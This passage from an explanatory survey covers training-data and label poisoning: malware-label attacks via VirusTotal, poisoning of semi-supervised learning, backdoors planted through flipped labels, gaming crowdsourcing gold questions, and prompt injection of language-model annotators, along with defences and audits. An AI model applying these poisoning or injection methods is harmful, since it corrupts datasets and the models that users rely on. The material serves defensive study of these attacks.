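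In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a method called AndroVenom. They added a small, inactive piece of known malware to harmless Android apps, in a place that common learning-based detectors ignore. They uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal, and engines flagged every one, with an average of 13 engines per app. As a check, they submitted 20,284 apps unpacked and rebuilt without adding anything, and no engine flagged any of them.

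To avoid polluting public data, the researchers simulated the second half of the attack. They slightly varied the features of the TikTok app, labelled the variants malicious and added them to a training set of about 33,000 apps. They then tested five detectors, each set to flag 1% of harmless apps. With only five variants, or 0.015% of the set, four of the detectors flagged the real TikTok in every run and the fifth did so in 80% of runs. The result depends heavily on the share of harmless apps the detectors are set to flag. At 0.1%, two of them never flagged TikTok after training on five variants, and one of those still didn't after 1,000.

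AndroVenom can only make harmless software look malicious, and it fails if the detector examines the place where the attacker hides the addition. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that can also make malicious software look harmless and requires no knowledge of the detector.

Their attack exploits a difference between antivirus engines and learning detectors. An antivirus engine often looks for an exact pattern, so a tiny change to a malicious file can remove the match, and a short fragment added to a harmless file can create one. A learning detector combines evidence from much more of the file. To hide malware from one engine, the researchers changed an average of about nine bytes per million. If a detector's features are the shares of each byte value in a file, changing nine bytes in a one-megabyte file moves any share by at most 0.0009 percentage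 points. The altered file therefore has almost the same features as the original but the opposite label. Training on several such copies makes the detector misclassify the original.

The clean-label dog picture that a network confuses with a fish relies on a similar mismatch, but its label is correct, while the labels here are usually false.

Yang and colleagues used 241,070 Windows programs, about half of them malicious, and ran 13 antivirus engines on their own computers. They trained eight detectors using six kinds of features, including byte statistics, program structure and images made from the files' bytes. Their targets were 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs, all of which the detectors classified correctly when trained on clean data. For each target, they added altered copies with false labels to the training data, then tested the detectors on the unaltered original. The table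 gives the share of targets misclassified, averaged over the eight detectors.

| Altered copies per target | Share of training set per target | Labels from Microsoft Defender alone | Labels from 13 engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 64.58% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 79.79% | 70.42% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 90.63% | 82.08% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 94.79% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 97.92% | 92.08% |

The shares in the second column are for one target. The researchers attacked all 60 targets at once, so in the last row the altered copies made up 3.7% of the training set. An attacker interested in one program wouldn't need that many. In a separate test, 100 altered copies of the ransomware WannaCry were enough to make all eight detectors classify the real WannaCry as harmless.

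The detectors' performance on other files barely changed, so an ordinary accuracy check would miss the attack. With labels from 13 engines, the strongest of six defences reduced the attack's success rate only from 92.08% to 82.14%. Most of these defences look for abnormal examples, but the altered copies closely resemble real programs.

The experiment assumes that the altered copies reach the training set. A builder who removes near-duplicates might keep only a few of the 100 copies, and the success rate fell to 56% with five copies per target.

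### What happened on VirusTotal

Yang and colleagues also submitted 30 altered harmless files and 30 altered malicious ones to VirusTotal. The table compares the average number of engines that flagged these files with the result for AndroVenom's apps. It also shows how two thresholds would treat a file with the average number of detections.

| Files | Engines flagging the original | Engines flagging the altered file | Threshold of 10 | Threshold of 40 |
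|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless Android apps (Lan and colleagues) | 0 | 13 | malicious | not counted as malicious |
| Harmless Windows programs | 0 | 25.9 | malicious | not counted as malicious |
| Windows malware | 52.4 | 29.4 | malicious | not counted as malicious |

The test confirms that an attacker can get harmless files labeled malicious under a common threshold. It shows only a potential risk of malicious files being labeled harmless, because 29 detections are far too many for a builder to treat a file as harmless. VirusTotal's query limits kept the researchers from trying to fool the remaining engines. They estimate that fooling those engines would still require changing less than 0.1% of a file, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove it would work.

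EMBER's threshold of 40 would have stopped the typical false alarm in both studies. But it would also have excluded the typical altered malware from the malicious examples, so a detector might never learn from it. An attacker could use this to keep new malware out of the training data without getting it labeled "harmless".

### Models that label their own training data

In semi-supervised learning, people label a few examples and the model predicts labels for the rest. When the model's confidence in a prediction is high enough, it trains on that prediction as if it were a correct label. Carlini (2021) showed in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* that an attacker can steer these predictions by adding only unlabelled examples.

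Suppose the attacker wants the model to call a particular picture of a truck, x*, a bird. The attacker takes a bird picture, x′, that the victim has already labelled, and adds a series of blends to the unlabelled data:

x_α = (1 − α)x′ + αx*, with α going from 0 to 1.

The first blend is the bird and the last is the truck. The model learns the labelled bird early in training and gives the same label to the next blend, which is nearly identical. It then trains on that guess, which makes it more likely to give the following blend the same label.

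In a simple version, a labelled bird is at 0 on a line, a labelled truck is at 10, and the target truck is at 7. In each round, any unlabelled point within 1.5 of a labelled point takes its label. Without an attack, the target gets no label, because the nearest labelled point is 3 away. If the attacker adds unlabelled points at 1.4, 2.8, 4.2 and 5.6, the target gets the label "bird" in the fifth round. In one of Carlini's training runs, the label reached the target after about 80 passes through the data.

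Carlini tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with only 40 labelled pictures. When the blends made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, or about 50 pictures, the attack succeeded in seven of eight attempts against FixMatch, the most accurate method tested. Across three recent methods and three datasets, the average success rate was 67% with 0.1% poisoned and 91% with 0.5%. Each setting was tested only eight times because training is slow. In a larger test of 1,600 models, trained for less time on half the unlabelled data, the attack succeeded 51% of the time.

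The attack works this well only if the attacker knows at least one of the victim's labelled pictures. Without that knowledge, only about half the attempts succeeded, even with 1% of the data poisoned. The rest still made the model misclassify the target, but not as the class the attacker chose.

More accurate methods were more vulnerable. The attack rarely worked against four older methods, which misclassified about 40% or more of the test pictures. Carlini hypothesizes that better methods extract more information from unlabelled data, including the attacker's. Labelling more pictures by hand sometimes helps. On CIFAR-10, going from 40 labels to 4,000 cut the attack's success rate against a method called MixMatch from five in eight to one in eight, but the rate against FixMatch stayed at seven in eight.

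Carlini also found a way to detect the blends. During training, the model's prediction for each blend changes soon after its prediction for a neighbouring blend, whereas its prediction for an ordinary picture is influenced by many others at once. When the attack succeeded, this difference separated all the blends from the clean pictures. The victim must then retrain without the blends, and Carlini expects future attacks to defeat the defence.

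An antivirus engine's verdict is already determined when the attacker submits a file, but a self-labelling model is still being trained. Someone attacking the model therefore has to influence labels it has not yet assigned.

### Language models as annotators

A language model used as an annotator is probably easier to test than a person, because an attacker can query a public model repeatedly. But it is probably harder to predict than an antivirus engine, because its answers to the same question may vary, the victim's instructions to it are usually private, and the victim may switch to a newer version.

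Suppose an attacker asks the model to label an example 20 times and gets the wanted label every time. If the victim uses the same model and instructions, the attacker can be 95% confident that q is at least 0.86, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. That is enough for an attacker who would lose three times as much from a wrong label as they would gain from the right one. If the victim uses different instructions, the 20 answers are weaker evidence.

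When a language model labels text, an attacker can also put instructions to the model in an example, such as a request to label it harmless, and the model may follow them. This is known as prompt injection. Attackers don't have this option with antivirus engines, and a human annotator would probably recognise the request as suspicious.

Neither Lan and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested language models as labellers, so their success rates may not apply to them. A language model can consider the whole meaning of a message, so changing a few characters is less likely to reverse its answer than to stop an antivirus engine from finding an exact match.

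### Is one automatic labeller easier to predict than a crowd?

A crowd can assign correct labels as predictably as software does, because a majority vote removes most individual mistakes. But software is much easier to exploit when the attacker wants a false label. Five security experts who examined a printer driver probably wouldn't call it malware because of an inactive fragment, but an engine that matches the fragment will flag it every time.

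Pooling several engines makes it harder to hide malware. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a file counted as harmless only if all 13 engines passed it. The researchers could reverse a single engine's verdict on 83% to 99% of malicious files, depending on the engine. If the engines failed independently, about 28% of files could get past all 13. If the same files tended to fool every engine, the figure could be as high as 83%. The 92.08% success rate doesn't reflect this difficulty, because it covers only targets for which the researchers had already obtained false labels.

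Pooling with this rule makes false alarms easier to cause, since one engine is enough to label a file malicious. The success rate against harmless targets still fell from 97.47% with Microsoft Defender to 87.50% with 13 engines. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger additions they made to trigger several engines, which made the copies less like the originals. But the rule needed only one engine to flag each file, so an attacker could have made smaller additions and perhaps avoided most of the drop.

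A shared labeller also spreads its errors further. A crowd's mistake usually affects one dataset, but a false verdict on VirusTotal can enter every dataset built from the same files. A company can correct an engine for all its users at once, as Microsoft did within eight hours, but a training set that already contains the old verdict will keep it unless its owner scans the files again.

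## How can the owner of a labelling process detect or withstand these attacks?

The owner of a labelling process can make wrong labels harder to place, search for those that get through, and train models so that a few wrong labels can't sway them. These defences work best against attackers who don't know about them. Checks on labels also miss attackers who rely on predicting the labels of the points they inject.

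### Questions with known answers

A requester can mix gold questions into the work and dismiss workers who get too many of them wrong. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default settings of the platform Figure Eight. Workers started with a quiz of ten gold questions, then saw pages with nine ordinary items and one gold question, and had to get 70% of the gold questions right. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides, so a worker who provides 400 labels would get 20 gold questions.

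Such a test catches random answers much more easily than occasional lies. Suppose an attacker gives a wrong answer to one item in ten, without knowing which items are gold, and is right 95% of the time on the rest. This attacker has about a 5% chance of scoring below 70% on 19 gold questions. An honest worker who is right 80% of the time has a 16% chance of failing the same test.

Workers who share information can do better, because gold questions appear more often than ordinary items. In a job with 2,000 ordinary items and 100 gold questions, three workers might answer each ordinary item. If every worker completes nine pages, each gold question appears about 14 times. Checco and colleagues designed a browser plug-in that exploits this:

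1. The plug-in computes a fingerprint of each question on a worker's screen. Nearly identical questions get nearly identical fingerprints.
2. It sends the fingerprints to a shared server, which counts how often each question has appeared.
3. Once the counts fall into two distinct groups, the plug-in marks the more frequent questions as probably gold.

They simulated the plug-in on records of real jobs, assuming that every worker used it and ignored the questions it did not mark. Average accuracy on the gold questions stayed above the 70% cut-off. In the easier conditions, workers needed only a fifth of the original time, because they answered only about two questions in ten properly. In a larger job with 76,183 answers, they saved about half the time.

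The attack is much weaker when few workers take part. If only 10% of workers shared fingerprints, they would save almost no time. But an attacker who wants wrong labels cares less about time, and could answer honestly until the counts became clear.

Checco and colleagues also gave real workers a version of the plug-in that correctly marked every gold question. The workers spent more time on the marked questions but didn't neglect the others, and their average accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. They were working for pay and had no reason to corrupt the labels, so the experiment doesn't show what a saboteur would do.

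Using a larger set of gold questions makes them harder to recognise, but raising the gold share from 4.4% to 12.4% would add an estimated 54% to the cost of the job, mainly because experts have to supply the answers. Showing the least-used gold questions first made no significant difference. Questions that a program generates afresh each time could defeat the counting if their fingerprints differed enough, but they take careful design.

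Preference labels are harder to check. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes a way to select gold questions from pairs of answers where the better one is highly certain. This is fair to honest annotators but leaves labels unchecked on pairs where the better answer is less clear.

### Reputation from disagreements

A requester without gold questions can use disagreements between workers to identify suspect workers. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2014), in *Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing*, penalise workers on items that received conflicting answers. In their "soft" version, workers who gave the same answer to an item split a penalty of 1 equally. If four workers label an email "spam" and one labels it "ham", each of the four gets 1/4 and the fifth gets 1. The requester averages each worker's penalties, removes the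 workers with the highest averages and merges the remaining workers' answers.

Colluders can turn these penalties against honest workers by outnumbering them. If three colluders answer "ham" and two honest workers answer "spam", each colluder gets a penalty of 1/3 and each honest worker gets 1/2. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (2017), by the same researchers, includes an example in which the soft version classifies every attacker as honest.

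The "hard" version gives a whole penalty to just one worker on each side of a disagreement, and chooses those workers to spread the penalties as evenly as possible. A few colluders who contradict honest workers on many items each receive more penalties than the honest workers do, because there are fewer colluders to share them.

For example, suppose 50 honest workers who never make mistakes each label 100 of 1,000 items, so that every item has five honest answers. Six colluders who contradict them on every item would win every majority vote by six to five. The hard version gives each honest worker 20 penalties and each colluder about 167. It then labels each item with the answer of whichever of its two penalised workers has the lower total, so it chooses the honest answer every time. The colluders could do better by choosing their answers more carefully. The 2014 paper's proof implies that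 their best strategy would corrupt between 100 and 240 of the 1,000 labels.

No rule that relies only on the answers can eliminate the threat. Suppose the same five honest people label a block of 100 items, and five colluders submit the reverse of their answers. Every item is tied, and the requester can't tell from the answers which group is honest. In the worst case, at least 50 of the labels will be wrong. Requesters can make this attack harder by giving each item a different combination of workers.

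On five real datasets, the hard version raised the average accuracy of majority voting from 80.0% to 82.5%, and that of Dawid–Skene from 81.6% to 84.7%. These figures are optimistic because they use whichever number of workers to remove, up to ten, gave the best accuracy, and a requester without the true answers couldn't know that number. The longer 2017 study reports an average improvement of 9.8% over six aggregation methods, again after removing up to ten workers.

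Removing malicious workers can also make the labels worse. In one simulation, attackers labelled many items and always lied. Removing the 15 workers with the highest penalties made Dawid–Skene produce 49% more wrong labels, because the method had been using their lies as evidence for the opposite answer.

*Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* presents a method that can estimate workers' error rates even if almost half of them collude perfectly, but each remaining worker must make mistakes independently and be equally accurate on every item. This assumption fails in real crowds whenever some items are harder than others.

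### Linked accounts and random assignment

These defences depend on how many of the workers are malicious, so it matters whether one person is running several accounts. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) reports that detecting this usually relies on technical data such as IP addresses. It also mentions newer crowdsourcing methods that use gold questions and group workers into clusters.

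An attacker can evade an address check by connecting through ordinary households, as the seller of Outlier accounts offered to do. *Man vs. Machine* (2014), a study of systems for detecting malicious crowd work, warns that attackers can also undermine detectors that learn from data by changing their behaviour or polluting the training data.

Suspiciously similar answers can reveal linked accounts, but only if the accounts label enough of the same items. Two honest workers who are each right 80% of the time on two-label items will agree on 68% of them. The chance that they agree on all of 20 shared items is about 0.05%, so a pair that does so is worth investigating. But an attacker who has 40 accounts and can choose which items each one labels could cast three votes on each of about 250 items without any two accounts sharing more than one item.

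Random assignment prevents an attacker from choosing which items to label. Suppose 10,000 items get five votes each, and the attacker casts 5% of the votes. An attacker who could choose items could place three votes on each of 833 items. With random assignment, only about 12 items would get three or more malicious votes. About 214 others would get exactly two, so a single honest mistake would make the merged label wrong. The attacker also couldn't target the items whose labels do the most damage.

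An attacker can corrupt a whole class without choosing particular items, but needs a large share of the votes. If honest workers never made mistakes, relabelling a quarter of all truck recordings would take about 36% of the votes.

Attackers can partly undo random assignment if workers are allowed to skip items, because they can keep skipping until they get one that is useful to them. Limiting skips prevents this, but makes honest workers label items they don't understand. Random assignment also doesn't work for spam and report buttons, because users choose what to report.

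### Which aggregation rules hold up?

Tahmasebian and colleagues tested eight aggregation rules on the product and tweet datasets from earlier attack studies and on simulated data. Some attackers lied about every item, while others lied only about chosen items. Each type had one version that knew only its own items and another that knew the aggregation rule and everyone's answers.

| Attacker lies about | Attacker knows | Most robust rule | Second |
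|---|---|---|---|
| everything | own items only | Dawid–Skene | LAA-S |
| everything | rule and all answers | LAA-S | KOS |
| chosen items | own items only | LAA-S | BCC |
| chosen items | rule and all answers | LAA-S | MV-Soft |

LAA-S is a neural network that turns workers' answers on an item into a label without explicitly scoring each worker's reliability. KOS gives each worker a single reliability score. BCC is a Bayesian relative of Dawid–Skene, and MV-Soft is majority voting with Jagabathula and colleagues' soft penalties.

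Dawid–Skene did badly when attackers lied only about chosen items, because their honest answers elsewhere gave them high reliability estimates. Since these attackers labelled everything else correctly, overall accuracy rose as more of them joined, and a requester who watched only that figure would think the crowd had improved. BCC's second place is hard to explain, because the study's detailed results describe BCC as especially vulnerable to the same attack.

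More answers per item generally helped, but no rule withstood attacks when half the workers were malicious. When attackers lied about every item, accuracy under several of the more sophisticated rules fell to zero once 40% to 50% of the workers were malicious.

### Relabelling by neighbours

After the answers are combined into a single set of labels, a defender can look for examples whose labels don't match those of similar examples. Paudice and colleagues find the k nearest neighbours of each training example and give the example their most common label if the share of neighbours with that label is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1.

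In the earlier example of ten emails, with ham at −5 to −1 and spam at 1 to 5, suppose an attacker relabels the email at 5 as ham. The defender uses k = 3 and η = 0.5. That email's three nearest neighbours, at 4, 3 and 2, are all labelled spam, so the rule restores its correct label and leaves the other labels unchanged.

If the attacker relabels the emails at 3, 4 and 5, though, the false labels keep one another from being corrected. Two of the three nearest neighbours of the email at 5 are now labelled ham, so it stays ham. The defence also makes the attack worse, because it changes the correctly labelled spam emails at 1 and 2 to ham, the label most of their neighbours now have.

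In Paudice and colleagues' experiments, relabelling worked well against their greedy attack. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error on the cancer and spam tasks was similar to that of a model trained on honest labels, and the error on the digits was only slightly higher. Relabelling slightly reduced accuracy when there was no attack.

Paudice and colleagues chose k using 100 validation examples that the attacker couldn't alter. The training set also had 100 examples, so the defender had as much trusted data as untrusted. The attacker didn't try to avoid the defence. Paudice and colleagues leave attackers who try to avoid detection, and flipped points that work together, to future work.

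### Auditing labels for a hidden backdoor

Finding useful neighbours is harder for pictures, because two photographs of the same kind of animal can have very different pixels. Defenders therefore usually compare the features that a neural network computes from each picture. Dey and Islam tested different networks for computing these features, using FLIP's label-only backdoor on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 flipped labels.

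They ranked pictures by how many of their nearest neighbours had a different label. The measure of success, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped label ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5. In an attack meant to make the model mistake dogs for cats, the same check scored:

- 0.546 with features from the network trained on the poisoned labels
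- 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels
- 0.995 with features from the first network after training on honest labels

The last result is only a comparison, since a defender with honest labels wouldn't need the check. It shows that the poisoned labels caused the failure. While fitting those labels, the network had learned to group the relabelled dogs with the cats.

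Dey and Islam's best audit against a non-adaptive attacker averages the DINOv2 features of each class. It flags any picture whose features match another class's average better than the average of its labelled class. They compared this audit with SPECTRE, a defence that searches the poisoned network's features and that Jha and colleagues had recommended against FLIP. With each method, they deleted the flagged pictures and retrained the model.

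| Attack | Defence | Pictures deleted | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | DINOv2 audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | DINOv2 audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

Even a model trained on honest labels classifies 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats, so the audit removed most of the backdoor's effect, but far from all. Dogs are harder to protect because some look like cats. An attacker could relabel 265 dogs as cats without giving any of them a label that differs from most of its neighbours' labels, but couldn't relabel even one truck as a deer this way.

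A better detection score doesn't guarantee a safer model. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUROC than the DINOv2 audit on the dog attack (0.959 against 0.951). But after the model was retrained on the pictures Confident Learning kept, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time, compared with 25.7% for the audit in the same test. This can happen because AUROC depends on the whole ranking, while the defender deletes only the pictures at the top.

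An attacker who knows the audit can choose flips that the audit will rate as unsuspicious. When the attacker did this in the dog attack, the audit found only 1.4% of the flips, while the simpler neighbour check found 58.5%. But avoiding the audit forced the attacker to give up flips that would have been more effective. In a related test, the attack succeeded less than 30% of the time even before the defender deleted anything.

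The audit adds about 8% to the computation needed to train the model once, whereas SPECTRE roughly doubles it, because the defender must first train a model on the poisoned data. CIFAR-10 is a favourable test because DINOv2's features are good enough to classify 96.3% of its pictures correctly by their nearest neighbours, so DINOv2 could have done almost all of the crowd's labelling. Dey and Islam warn that the audit might not work on medical scans or satellite images, which look unlike the pictures DINOv2 learned from.

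### Guarantees against a few flips

Some training methods can guarantee that no set of up to r label flips would change a particular prediction. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), by Rosenfeld and colleagues, obtains such guarantees by adding random noise to the labels. In principle, the defender flips each label with a fixed probability, trains a model and records its prediction, then repeats this many times and uses the most common prediction as the final answer.

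Suppose each label has a 0.4 probability of being randomly flipped and a 0.6 probability of keeping its value, and 95% of the models trained this way classify an email as spam. If an attacker has already flipped a label, its two probabilities swap, so one malicious flip can multiply the probability of any particular set of noisy labels by at most 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5.

The share of models that predict "ham" starts at 5%. After five malicious flips it can be at most 5% × 1.5⁵, or 38%, so "spam" is still the most common prediction. After six flips the limit is 57%, and the guarantee no longer holds. Tighter calculations can give a stronger guarantee from the same numbers.

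The guarantee also applies when the labels the defender received may already have been flipped. If the attacker flipped at most five of them, training on the original labels would have given the same answer. That answer could still be wrong, because the model could have made the same mistake without an attack.

This defence lowers accuracy because the models have to learn from very noisy labels, but less noise gives a weaker guarantee. With a flip probability of 10%, one malicious flip can multiply a probability by nine, so the same 95% majority would be safe against only one flip. Repeated training also takes a lot of computation unless the model is simple.

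Another method, partition aggregation, splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. Suppose 40 of 50 models classify an email as spam. Each flip affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. After 14 flips, "spam" still wins by at least 26 to 24. But each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data, which may make it less accurate. The guarantees in both examples cover far too few flips to rule out an attack such as FLIP with 1,000 flips.

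*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* starts from an ordinary dataset and estimates how few label changes would alter one prediction. It defines the answer as the smallest number of changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and also gives the chosen input the attacker's label. Deciding whether this number is below a given limit is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The study therefore calculates two bounds:

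- For a lower bound, it splits the data into small parts, finds the exact answer for each part and adds them up. A classifier that fits the whole dataset must also fit every part, so the sum can't exceed the true answer.
- For an upper bound, it adds many copies of the chosen input with the attacker's label and trains a classifier. Relabelling every original example that this classifier gets wrong would produce a dataset that it fits perfectly.

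Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% to 31% of the training labels. In one case, changing two labels among 1,404 handwritten digits allowed a linear classifier to classify a particular 0 as a 4. But an attacker can't be sure that training will produce that classifier. When the researchers changed the labels they had identified in the digit data, the trained model gave the attacker's intended answer only 17% of the time on average.

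The larger bounds are not safety margins. The definition requires a perfect fit, but real classifiers misclassify some training examples, so the bounds also count labels that the model would have got wrong anyway. On a dataset of film reviews, the upper bound averaged 1,758 labels, while an older method that knew the victim's model needed about 67 on average, and its changes worked 61% of the time. Even the lower bound isn't a guarantee for a model that tolerates training errors, since such a model could change its prediction after fewer flips.

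### What a small trusted set can do

Many defences need a trusted set. Neighbour relabelling can use one to choose k, and RONI uses one to measure the damage done by new emails. A trusted set can also reveal a drop in performance, but only if it contains the kind of input the attacker has targeted. Only about 2.7% of the vehicle recordings were of trucks, so a random trusted set of 100 recordings would contain two or three trucks on average, and would have a 6% chance of containing none. The owner would do better to collect a fixed number of examples from each class.

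Rechecking a random sample of the training labels seldom catches a small attack. If an attacker has flipped 0.5% of the labels, a sample of 20 has only about a 10% chance of including a flipped one. Checking the recordings labelled "truck" wouldn't help either, because the flipped recordings are now among the thousands labelled "car".

An audit can reduce the number of labels people need to recheck. In Dey and Islam's truck attack, an expert could recheck 2,981 flagged pictures instead of all 50,000, and correct the labels rather than delete the pictures. The audit found 91.3% of the flips in the truck attack but only 67.7% in the dog attack, using a cut-off the defender could set without knowing which labels were false. Dey and Islam tested only deletion, so they don't show how much better correction would be.

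### When every label is correct

Suppose a panel of experts labels 101 dictionary emails and agrees that all of them are spam. No expert fails a gold question or loses reputation. The emails' nearest neighbours are one another, all with the same label, so comparing neighbours' labels shows no mismatch. A guarantee against label flips doesn't help either, because the attacker hasn't flipped any labels.

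The owner can instead limit how much any one source affects the model. In the earlier SpamBayes example, 101 attack emails raised a rare word's score from 0 to 0.91. If they all came from one sender and the filter counted each sender's emails as one, the score would rise only to 0.09. The attacker could get around this with about 16 senders, enough for the filter to treat the word as evidence of spam. This limit works much better where new identities are hard to get.

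Partition aggregation can also limit the influence of each source. If all the data from one source goes into the same part, that source can change at most one vote, whether its labels are true or false. Unlike RONI and many other checks, this method doesn't require judging whether an example is harmful.

Limits on influence can also reduce the contribution of honest sources that differ from the rest. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, trained a digit classifier across ten connected devices, each holding pictures of only one digit. One device had flipped labels. In one of two network layouts, a plain weighted average of the devices' models did better than five rules designed to resist malicious devices. Those rules reduce the influence of unusual models, and every honest device's model was unusual because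 no other device had examples of its digit.

Provenance records let the owner undo an attack, though they don't prevent one. For each example, the owner can store who supplied it, when it arrived, and which person or program version labelled it. If a source turns out to be malicious, the owner can remove everything it supplied and retrain. The owner can also use the date of each antivirus verdict to find which files to scan again after a company corrects a false alarm. For data from the web, a cryptographic fingerprint of each file shows whether it has changed since collection, but not whether the original was safe. An attacker could replace a file by buying an expired domain, for instance.

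The owner can also test the effect of new data before using it, as RONI does with single emails and Kaspersky did with entire new versions of its filter. Testing all the data from one source together can reveal an effect too small to see in any single example, and it needs far fewer training runs. Paudice and colleagues note that testing each example separately scales poorly, and mention influence functions, which estimate an example's effect without retraining.

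Such a test reveals only changes that affect the examples it includes, so a company that expects competing bids could add last year's bids to its test mail. If a new batch of spam made the filter start blocking those bids, the company could hold that batch back before this year's bids arrived.
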